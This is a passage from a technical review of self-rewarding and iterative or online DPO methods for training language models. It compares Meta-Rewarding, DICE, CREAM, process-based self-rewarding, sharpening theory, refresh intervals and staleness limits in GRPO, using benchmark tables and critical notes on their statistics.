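| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | MT-Bench: other categories | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.94% | 1,092 | 3.83 | 8.55 | 60.3 |
| After one round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 4.05 | 8.79 | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 4.17 | 9.10 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds and passed Llama 2-Chat 70B's 13.87%. But longer answers inflate raw win rates like these, and the answers became more than twice as long, so length may account for much of the improvement. The researchers also preferred the later models' answers in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but people can favour long answers too.

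Self-rewarding training did not improve the AlpacaEval win rate on mathematical and logical questions, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues point out that the Open Assistant dataset contains few reasoning tasks, and suggest that their training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

As with Zephyr, the contrast between good and bad answers was essential. When the researchers added only answers with perfect scores (11,254 of them) to the SFT data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

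### Whether the judge improved

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on human rankings held out from training. The table shows the effects of the seed judging data and self-training separately.

| Model | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without judging examples | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| SFT with judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| After one round of self-training | 80.4% | 0.331 |
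| After two rounds of self-training | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Agreement rose by 16.6 points, 13.6 from the seed data and only 3.0 from self-training. The test set had 541 answers to about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs, so each percentage has a standard error of nearly two points and the three-point rise could be chance. Rank correlation, however, rose mostly during self-training. The evidence that self-training improves the model's judging therefore depends on the measure, and it comes from a single run.

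The seed judging data also increased the number of usable preference pairs. Without it, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly every answer a 4, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. Training without this data still improved on the SFT baseline, but by much less.

Smaller models have the same difficulty. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, applied the judging method to Mistral-7B and found that more than 80% of its answers received a 4. At that rate, if the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each once, all four would receive a 4 for at least 41% of prompts. A 70-billion-parameter model partly avoids this problem, but few groups outside industry labs could afford to train one, which limits the method's value as a cheap substitute.

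Xu and colleagues therefore removed the judge. They prompt the model to write one answer worth 10 out of 10, which they use as the chosen answer, and another worth a lower score, which they use as the rejected answer. They raise the lower score from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the two answers become harder to tell apart. Their best length-controlled win rate was 34.5%. However, their starting models had already been trained on preference data with a SimPO-style loss, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had reached 32.1% with SimPO alone.

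### Training the judge with a meta-judge

In the original method, DPO trains only on pairs of answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the judge. In a third role, as meta-judge, the model reads two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with SFT on the same seed judging data, and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts. The model wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each answer 11 times, producing 385,000 judgments per round. For each prompt, the meta-judge took the answer whose scores varied most and compared the judgments of it in pairs, with each pair in both orders. A chess-style rating formula turned the results into a score for each judgment. DPO then used pairs of the best and worst judgments, along with the usual pairs of answers.

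A second change controlled answer length. The chosen answer was the shortest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer was the longest of those scoring near the bottom. The ordinary self-rewarding run used for comparison had the same length control.

| Measure and method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate: self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
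| Length-controlled win rate: Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Judge's agreement with people: self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people: Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Before SFT, the model's win rate was 22.9%. Meta-Rewarding finished 3.9 points ahead of ordinary self-rewarding, but a better judge was probably not the reason. Only the first two rounds trained the judge, and most of the lead in win rate appeared in the fourth. The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and ended where it had started. The two runs also used different length-control settings. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

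Under ordinary self-rewarding, the answers kept getting better, but the judge agreed with people slightly less at the end than at the start. The 70-billion-parameter model's gain in agreement with people therefore did not carry over to this smaller model. However, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 about the best and worst of the original Llama model's answers rose from 61.7% to 64.4%, so whether the judge improved depends on the measure.

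The meta-judge also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

External labels gave a similar result with much less compute, since a single round of DPO with PairRM's labels had already brought the same Llama model to 40.3%.

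### Using DPO's implicit reward as the judge

A model that has been through DPO already contains another judge. Its implicit reward scores any answer by comparing two probabilities, without a judging prompt or a written justification. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a loop called DICE on this score. Each round samples 16 answers per prompt from the latest policy $\pi_t$ and ranks them by

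$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model from before the last round of DPO, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\alpha$ sets a length penalty. The best and worst answers form a pair, and DPO trains with $\pi_t$ as the new reference.

The effect is easiest to see without the penalty. If the next round fitted this reward exactly, with the same $\beta$, the policy would become

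$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

Each answer's log-probability would then change by the same amount and in the same direction as in the previous round, apart from a constant. DICE in effect repeats the last step of preference training. This may help if that step taught the model something useful, but it also repeats any bias towards long answers.

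DICE counters this in two ways. It chooses $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. Without the penalty, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. DICE also draws half of each round's pairs from the original preference dataset, to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from that data.

| Length-controlled win rate | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B after DPO |
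|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Two more rounds on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Two rounds with a judging prompt | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

DICE clearly beat the judging prompt here, although that baseline had no seed judging data. Most of the gain came from the length penalty. In one round on Zephyr, the implicit reward alone raised the win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the penalty raised it to 18.9%, and mixing in the original pairs made almost no difference in that round. Doubling the penalty cut the win rate to 14.4% and made answers less than half as long.

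How well the implicit reward works as a judge is less clear. Chen and colleagues compared its preferences with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of the policy's own answers. The two agreed on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. But the pairs came from the dataset DICE had built, which the implicit reward had helped to select, and this may have given it an advantage. The preference-distillation experiments described earlier favoured a separate reward model.

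Chen and colleagues ran DICE on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, so the method suits small groups much better than self-judging with a 70-billion-parameter model. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

### Discounting unreliable labels

Every method so far treats its own verdicts as certain, even when two answers are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, estimate how far to trust the labels by checking whether they are stable. Their method also judges with an implicit reward, measured against the model from before SFT. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss then mixes each pair with its reverse:

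$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c\succ y_r)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r\succ y_c)$$

If $C$ is 0.73, as in one of the Llama-3 rounds, training stops widening the gap between the two implicit rewards once it reaches about 1, much as with DP3O's soft targets. The algorithm uses one value of $C$ for the whole dataset, so it discounts every label equally, even though it was motivated by some pairs being less reliable than others.

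Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on two models of about 7 billion parameters, using five benchmarks covering science, common sense and school mathematics. They compared it with ordinary self-rewarding, which also used the implicit reward, and with an external reward model with access to the correct answers.

| Average accuracy | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 48.00 | 80.99 |
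| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| CREAM, round 1 | 48.83 | 81.72 |
| CREAM, round 2 | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| External reward, round 1 | 58.86 | 83.09 |
| External reward, round 2 | 59.35 | 82.12 |

Ordinary self-rewarding badly damaged the weaker model, Llama-2. CREAM prevented this, but it improved Llama-2 by only 1.2 points over SFT, compared with 10.0 for the external reward. On Llama-3, CREAM matched the external reward without using any correct answers. A hand-tuned fixed discount gave 49.95 and 81.29, so softening the labels alone accounts for part of the benefit.

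Consistency is also a limited sign of quality, because two versions of one model can share the same mistakes. By the second round on Llama-3, successive models agreed on 92% of pairs, but no self-judging method's ranking accuracy rose above 70%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the implicit reward with a judging prompt, accuracy fell from the first round.

### Judging single steps in mathematics

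A single score for a long solution gives little information about which line contains the error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, therefore had the model judge and train on individual steps. At each point in a solution, the model proposes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, from which the solution continues, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. DPO treats the problem and all earlier steps as the prompt, so its loss compares only the two candidates.

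A separate test with GPT-4o supports the change from scores to comparisons. The model's verdicts matched human verdicts 88% of the time when it compared two steps, but only 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. After SFT, three rounds of step-level training raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the smaller model's average from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger model's from 57.1% to 55.8%.

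These averages are fragile because two of the six benchmarks, both based on competitions, are very small. Eight more correct answers on their 70 combined questions account for about four fifths of the larger model's gain. That model gained only about one point each on GSM8K and the larger MATH benchmark.

As at Meta, the models learned to judge from the seed data. SFT raised accuracy on held-out step comparisons from 57.2% to 92.8% for the smaller model and from 73.4% to 95.6% for the larger. After three rounds of self-training, accuracy was 92.2% and 95.6%, respectively. OpenAI's o1 wrote the seed judgments, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that agreed with a reward model trained on step-by-step human labels, so much of the knowledge about what makes a good step came from outside the models.

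### How a model can gain without outside information

As the table shows, none of these methods was completely self-contained. But during the training rounds, only the model labeled its new answers, and the answers still tended to improve.

| Method | Judge | Where the judge's knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding (2024) | The model, using a judging prompt | Pretraining and human rankings |
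| Meta-Rewarding | The same, trained by a meta-judge | The same, plus Llama-3's earlier preference training |
| DICE | Implicit reward | GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback |
| CREAM | Implicit reward with softened labels | About 3,400 human-written examples |
| Process-based | The model, comparing steps | o1's judgments and human step labels |

A language model samples its answers, so it often produces one that it would rate below another it could have given. Training can make the answers it already rates highly more likely. This adds no new facts, but it brings the model's typical answer closer to its best one.

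The simplest version uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the RLHF objective, with the current model as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to sum to one, which researchers call sharpening. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible answers, and $\beta$ is 1. After one round, the probabilities are 46%, 36% and 18%. After two rounds they are 58%, 34% and 9%, and after five the first answer has a probability of almost 99%.

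Accuracy rises from 40% to 99% without any outside information if the first answer is correct, but falls from 35% to about 1% if the second is. Sharpening helps only on questions where the model's most likely answer is right more often than its random samples are. A judging prompt relaxes this condition, because the model may rate a good answer highly even if it rarely writes it. Its judgments must still be right more than half the time, which may explain why self-rewarding helped least in mathematics.

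Sharpening can change a model's output even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. The most probable complete answer begins with B, at 40% against 30% for each answer beginning with A, but greedy decoding starts with A. Once sharpening raises a complete answer's probability above 50%, greedy decoding always finds it, because each of its tokens is then the most probable at its position.

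### The 2026 guarantees and their limits

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, published the first mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding in early 2026. They study the log-probability reward and a version of DPO with a squared loss. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the answer that the round-$t$ model considers most probable. Their measure of a poor starting model is

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

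which is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers.

Their first theorem covers a single round with $n$ training pairs. For any self-rewarding algorithm, there are hard cases in which the share of prompts where the new model gives its top answer a probability of one half or less is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from. A model that starts with little confidence may therefore need very many pairs.

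The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its own top answer. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the term containing $\kappa_0$ fades exponentially as rounds are added. The theorem rests on four conditions:

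- The class of available policies contains the exact solution to the training objective.
- For every prompt and in every round, the top answer has a probability of at least $c$.
- The top answer's log-probability exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$.
- The coefficient $\beta$ is no larger than the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start, but the bound supports this less than it seems to. The second condition also applies to the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, even when $T$ is 1, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The assumption about $c$ already excludes most of the difficulty that the rounds are supposed to remove.

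Long answers are a further problem because the probability of any complete answer is tiny. If the top token has a probability of at most 0.9 at each position, a 200-token answer has a probability below one in a billion. The bound would then be informative only with more than a billion training pairs per round, but Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand. The theorem fits short answers, such as a choice among a few options, much better than open-ended conversation.

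The guarantee also concerns the model's confidence, not its correctness. The model itself defines $y_T^*$, so a model that grows certain of a wrong answer still satisfies the theorem. The analysis does not cover judging prompts or the implicit rewards in DICE and CREAM, which divide by a reference model's probability. Fu and colleagues extend their result to linear softmax models, which score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features, but not to Transformers, which all the models in these experiments use.

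## How often the samples must be refreshed

Most of the loops described so far refresh their answers two to five times per run, while PPO does so at every step. DPO does not require either schedule. The refresh interval $s$ is the number of updates the trainer makes before copying its weights to the generator, the copy of the model that writes the answers. Offline training has $s=\infty$, online training has $s=1$, and iterative and semi-online training lie in between.

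### What a short interval costs

At $s=1$, the generator and the trainer take turns. The generator can't start a batch until the last update has finished, and the trainer can't start until the slowest answer is complete. If generating a batch takes time $G$, an update $L$ and a copy $C$, every update costs $G+L+C$. With a longer interval, the answers for all $s$ batches come from the same weights, so many machines can write them in parallel and in any order. If the generators keep up, the trainer waits only for the first batch after each copy, and the average time per update falls to about

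$$L+\frac{G+C}{s}$$

Suppose generation takes 60 seconds, an update 30 and a copy 5. Including its share of generation and copying, each update takes 95 seconds at $s=1$, 36.5 at $s=10$ and about 31 at $s=100$, so most of the saving comes from raising $s$ from 1 to 10. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that copying less often also makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

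Copying weights takes little time between neighbouring machines but longer over slow links. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) measured update times for a 139.5 MB adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. With full copies, each update took 24.2 seconds at 125 megabits per second and 33.1 seconds at half that speed. Sending a compressed version about 60 times smaller kept the time near 16 seconds. A complete model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 GB, more than 100 times the size of the adapter.

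Longer intervals make the answers used for training staler. With an interval of $s$ updates, the first update after a copy uses fresh answers and the last uses answers that are $s-1$ updates old, for an average age of $(s-1)/2$. Asynchronous systems instead keep a constant lag so that generation and training always overlap. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives an example in which an interval of four produces ages of 0, 1, 2 and 3, while a fixed offset of four makes every batch four updates old. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) achieves some overlap without staleness because the trainer processes finished answers while the generator is still writing others from the same weights.

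### Online AI Feedback

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first fully described the $s=1$ extreme for DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The annotator, a separate language model, compares each pair of new answers in both orders and averages its scores. The policy takes one DPO step, then writes new answers.

The policy's weights now affect the pairs as well as the loss, but the method treats each new pair as fixed data when computing the gradient, so it needs no reinforcement learning. It still requires a lot of generation. With a batch of 128 prompts, each update takes 256 new answers and 256 comparisons, or about a million of each over 4,000 updates.

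Guo and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-XS on three tasks, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as annotator. People then compared the results with those of offline DPO.

| Task | Online DPO wins | Ties | Offline DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around 3,500 updates, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 updates.

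The comparison changes the labels as well as the answers, since offline DPO learned from existing human preferences. In a further experiment on summarisation, fresh answers did not make up for a weak annotator. With Google's Gemini Pro as judge, online DPO won 82.1% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the annotator, 46.7% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, a model of the same size as the policy.

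Online DPO also wrote much longer answers, although human raters scored them higher than the other methods' answers of the same length. Changing the annotator's instructions could control their length. Instructing it to prefer very short answers cut the helpfulness model's average length from about 120 tokens to 40, but the human quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the SFT model's 3.19. *Direct Advantage Regression* later criticised the method for reducing the annotator's judgment to a binary choice.

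### One model at several refresh intervals

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, varied how often the samples were refreshed in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. Even the offline runs used that model's own answers, so the comparison tests the effect of the answers' age, not of using a different model's answers. Training used 32 H200 GPUs, and generation used another 8.

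The mathematics task used about 257,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, after filtering and setting aside test problems. A program checked each final answer, and each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. Problems for which the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect produced no pair. The chat task used 1,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ throughout.

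For comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues trained GRPO only at $s=1$, because they thought its use with stale answers was poorly understood. The math scores below are average accuracies over 50 generated solutions per problem, with the reported standard errors.

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 ± 1.6 | 33.9 ± 0.6 | 23.7 ± 5.2 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 ± 1.6 | 36.4 ± 0.6 | 28.8 ± 7.0 |
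| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 ± 1.2 | 39.3 ± 0.4 | 35.1 ± 5.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 39.4 ± 0.5 | 31.4 ± 4.3 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 32.9 ± 5.2 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 ± 1.3 | 38.8 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 5.1 |

GRPO used eight answers per problem here. With four it scored 55.7 on Math500, and with twelve 57.6.

The published chat table appears to have its two middle columns swapped. The column labelled AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge has uneven intervals, which the paper otherwise uses for Arena-Hard. The other middle column matches the AlpacaEval scores that a later table reports under GPT-4o (32.0 for the starting model and 62.8 for online DPO). The table below corrects the order. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates with standard errors, and Arena-Hard scores have 95% intervals in brackets.

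| Training | $s$ | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 ± 1.3 | 32.0 ± 1.6 | 21.3 (−2.2, +1.7) | 27.8 (−2.1, +1.8) |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2 ± 1.5 | 39.4 ± 1.7 | 38.3 (−2.8, +2.2) | 38.2 (−2.1, +2.9) |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 ± 1.0 | 61.1 ± 1.6 | 59.4 (−1.6, +1.4) | 43.0 (−1.6, +1.6) |
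| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 ± 1.2 | 58.5 ± 1.5 | 60.7 (−1.9, +2.4) | 49.8 (−2.2, +2.2) |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 ± 1.0 | 62.8 ± 1.5 | 60.1 (−1.8, +1.6) | 50.4 (−1.7, +1.9) |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 ± 1.2 | 59.1 ± 1.4 | 55.0 (−1.7, +1.8) | 54.3 (−1.5, +1.6) |

The swap also slightly changes the paper's summary figures. Online DPO's reported advantage over offline DPO, averaged over both judges, is 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. With the columns in the right order, these figures become 57.8% and 44.4%.

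Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. DPO scored 7.9 points higher on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and GRPO scored 3.9 points higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. On mathematics, neither adding a likelihood term to the DPO loss nor pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one made a clear difference.

The high chat scores should be read with caution. After online DPO on chat tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval by 62.8 to 43.5, with GPT-4o as the judge, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Its answers also grew longer because Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to longer answers, although Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for this when choosing checkpoints. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided the loss in mathematics, and the model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

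### The share of gain recovered

Dividing each method's improvement over the starting model by online DPO's improvement makes the refresh intervals comparable across tests. On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3, so offline DPO achieved 56% of the online gain. The margins below combine the reported errors, treating them as independent and converting the Arena-Hard confidence intervals to standard errors.

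| Test and judge | Offline DPO | $s=100$ | $s=10$ | $s=5$ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 56 ± 17% | 102 ± 15% | 87 ± 14% | – | 95 ± 15% |
| NuminaMath | 44 ± 13% | 95 ± 11% | 96 ± 12% | – | 86 ± 12% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | 46 ± 3% | – | 97 ± 3% | 92 ± 3% | 86 ± 3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | 24 ± 7% | – | 94 ± 7% | 86 ± 6% | 88 ± 6% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | 44 ± 4% | – | 98 ± 3% | 102 ± 4% | 87 ± 3% |
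| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 46 ± 6% | – | 67 ± 5% | 97 ± 6% | 117 ± 6% |

AMC23 has too few problems to be useful, since offline DPO's share there is 55% with a margin of 86.

Offline DPO recovered roughly half of the gain or less, and semi-online DPO usually recovered most of it. Finer distinctions are unreliable. On Math500, the data can't distinguish between $s=100$, $s=10$ and $s=1$, and offline DPO's true share could easily be 40% or 70%. The chat margins look tighter, but changing the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o cut offline DPO's share on AlpacaEval from 46% to 24%. The 97% recovery for $s=10$ also doesn't hold throughout the table, since the same model recovered only 67% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

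These margins also cover only the noise in evaluating finished models, not the variation between repeated training runs. That variation may matter, because $s=100$ scored higher than $s=10$ on Math500, and $s=10$ higher than $s=5$ on AlpacaEval, though fresher answers should not make a model worse. The error margins for mathematics, however, may be too large. They are about the size expected from one solution per problem, and averaging 50 should reduce the sampling noise about sevenfold.

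Two other differences may have widened the gap between offline and semi-online training. On mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed. On chat, 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each amount to 48 passes over 1,000 prompts. If the offline run reused one set of pairs, it trained on answers that were far less varied as well as older. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tries to separate the effect of variety from that of age by shuffling the pairs from an online run.

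### Why an interval of 100 is still short

An interval of 100 updates is much shorter than a round in the classic loop. With 64 problems per update, one pass over the mathematics data takes about 4,000 updates, so the generator receives new weights about 40 times. A three-round loop that split the same problems evenly would refresh about every 1,300 updates. Dong and colleagues' recipe trains twice on 20,000 prompts in each round, so it processes 40,000 prompts between refreshes, compared with 6,400 at $s=100$. The success of $s=100$ therefore doesn't show that three rounds are enough.

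The same number of updates between copies can also have different effects on different tasks. On chat, one pass took only 32 updates, and Lanchantin and colleagues found $s=100$ too unstable to use. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. A suitable interval depends on how far the policy moves between copies, which the number of updates measures only roughly.

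Lanchantin and colleagues argue that semi-online training should save time, but they report no running times. Others have still adopted it for its convenience. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to design protein sequences, uses semi-online DPO to avoid building a system that generates and evaluates samples during training. *SVSR* (2026) refreshes its pairs at scheduled intervals for a model that reasons about images, with a stronger model as judge.

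### Which losses tolerate stale answers

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already compared losses on the same scale. They generated $N$ batches of answers from one version of the policy, then made $N$ updates before generating more, so $N$ corresponds to $s$. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Each run lasted 256 updates, so $N=64$ meant only four rounds of generation, which is close to the classic loop.

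PPO did best at $N=1$. Its win rate barely changed at $N=2$ but fell steadily as $N$ grew. RLOO, a simpler reinforcement-learning method without a value model, also got much worse. Online DPO kept much more of its performance and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Because it samples two answers per prompt where the others sample one, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried SFT on the better of two answers. This did not preserve performance as $N$ grew, which suggests that DPO tolerates larger $N$ because it contrasts the two answers.

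DPO may tolerate older samples better than PPO because a preference pair records only that one answer is better than another, which remains true whichever policy wrote them. PPO's update estimates how the current policy's expected reward will change, so it needs a correction when an older policy wrote the answers. Its clipping also removes the gradient from many tokens once their probabilities have changed.

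Larger policies tolerated staler samples. At 410 million parameters, some runs with long intervals between refreshes ended far from the best result, while at 2.8 billion even $N=64$ came fairly close to it. Enlarging the reward model did not help in the same way.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built a system in which some GPUs generate samples while others train, so the training samples are always one update old. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 human-written demonstrations and trained it with online DPO on eight H100 GPUs. Synchronous and asynchronous training both reached a 57.2% win rate against human-written answers, up from 31.8% after SFT, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. Both runs used the same fast generation software, but in the smaller summarisation experiments only the asynchronous runs used it, so part of the speed-up there came from the software rather than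 from generating and training at the same time.

On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training and 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training. When the summarisation runs used idle GPUs to generate four answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst, they reached the same win rate in half as many updates, but the policy drifted further from its starting point.

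### Staleness limits and corrections in 2026

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much staleness ordinary GRPO can tolerate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, they trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, varying the refresh interval and the learning rate. The pattern was the same for both sizes. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed.

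| Interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In these runs, training was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and collapsed when the product reached $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Longer runs of the larger model, at an interval of 32, remained stable up to a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$. A threshold makes sense because the product limits how far the policy can move before the next copy. Among the unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and rewards may rise for hundreds of updates first. The timings are coarse because Song and colleagues date a collapse to the first copy of the model that shows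 it. Most settings were also run only once.

Doubling the interval thus requires roughly halving the learning rate, which slows learning and may cancel some of the time saved. With DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues trained stably on mathematics at an interval of 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of these two numbers is about 40 times the highest value at which GRPO was stable. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B with GRPO collapsed after 64 updates at the same learning rate and an interval of 16. But the DPO runs also used an optimiser setting that damps small updates, so the choice of loss may not explain all of it.

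Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the problem to importance weights, the ratios that correct for an older policy having written the answers. As the answers age, a few weights become very large and those answers dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of eight, which drops to 3.2 if one weight is 8 and the other seven are 1. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtract a baseline chosen to reduce the noise. With these corrections, training remained stable on answers 128 updates old.

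*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes further, with a modification that kept accuracy comparable to GRPO's at a staleness level of 1,024. In an asynchronous run, it cut training time from 22.3 to 17.4 hours and the share of time the trainer spent waiting for answers from 24.2% to 0.6%. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while needing fewer samples. DPO stood out in the 2024 comparison for tolerating stale answers, but these newer methods tolerate them too.

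## Cost and performance compared with PPO and GRPO

DPO is no longer the only method that can train on stale answers, so whether it is still worth choosing depends on its cost and the quality of the resulting model. Costs are easiest to compare at a single model size, and 8 billion parameters is typical of the experiments described so far.

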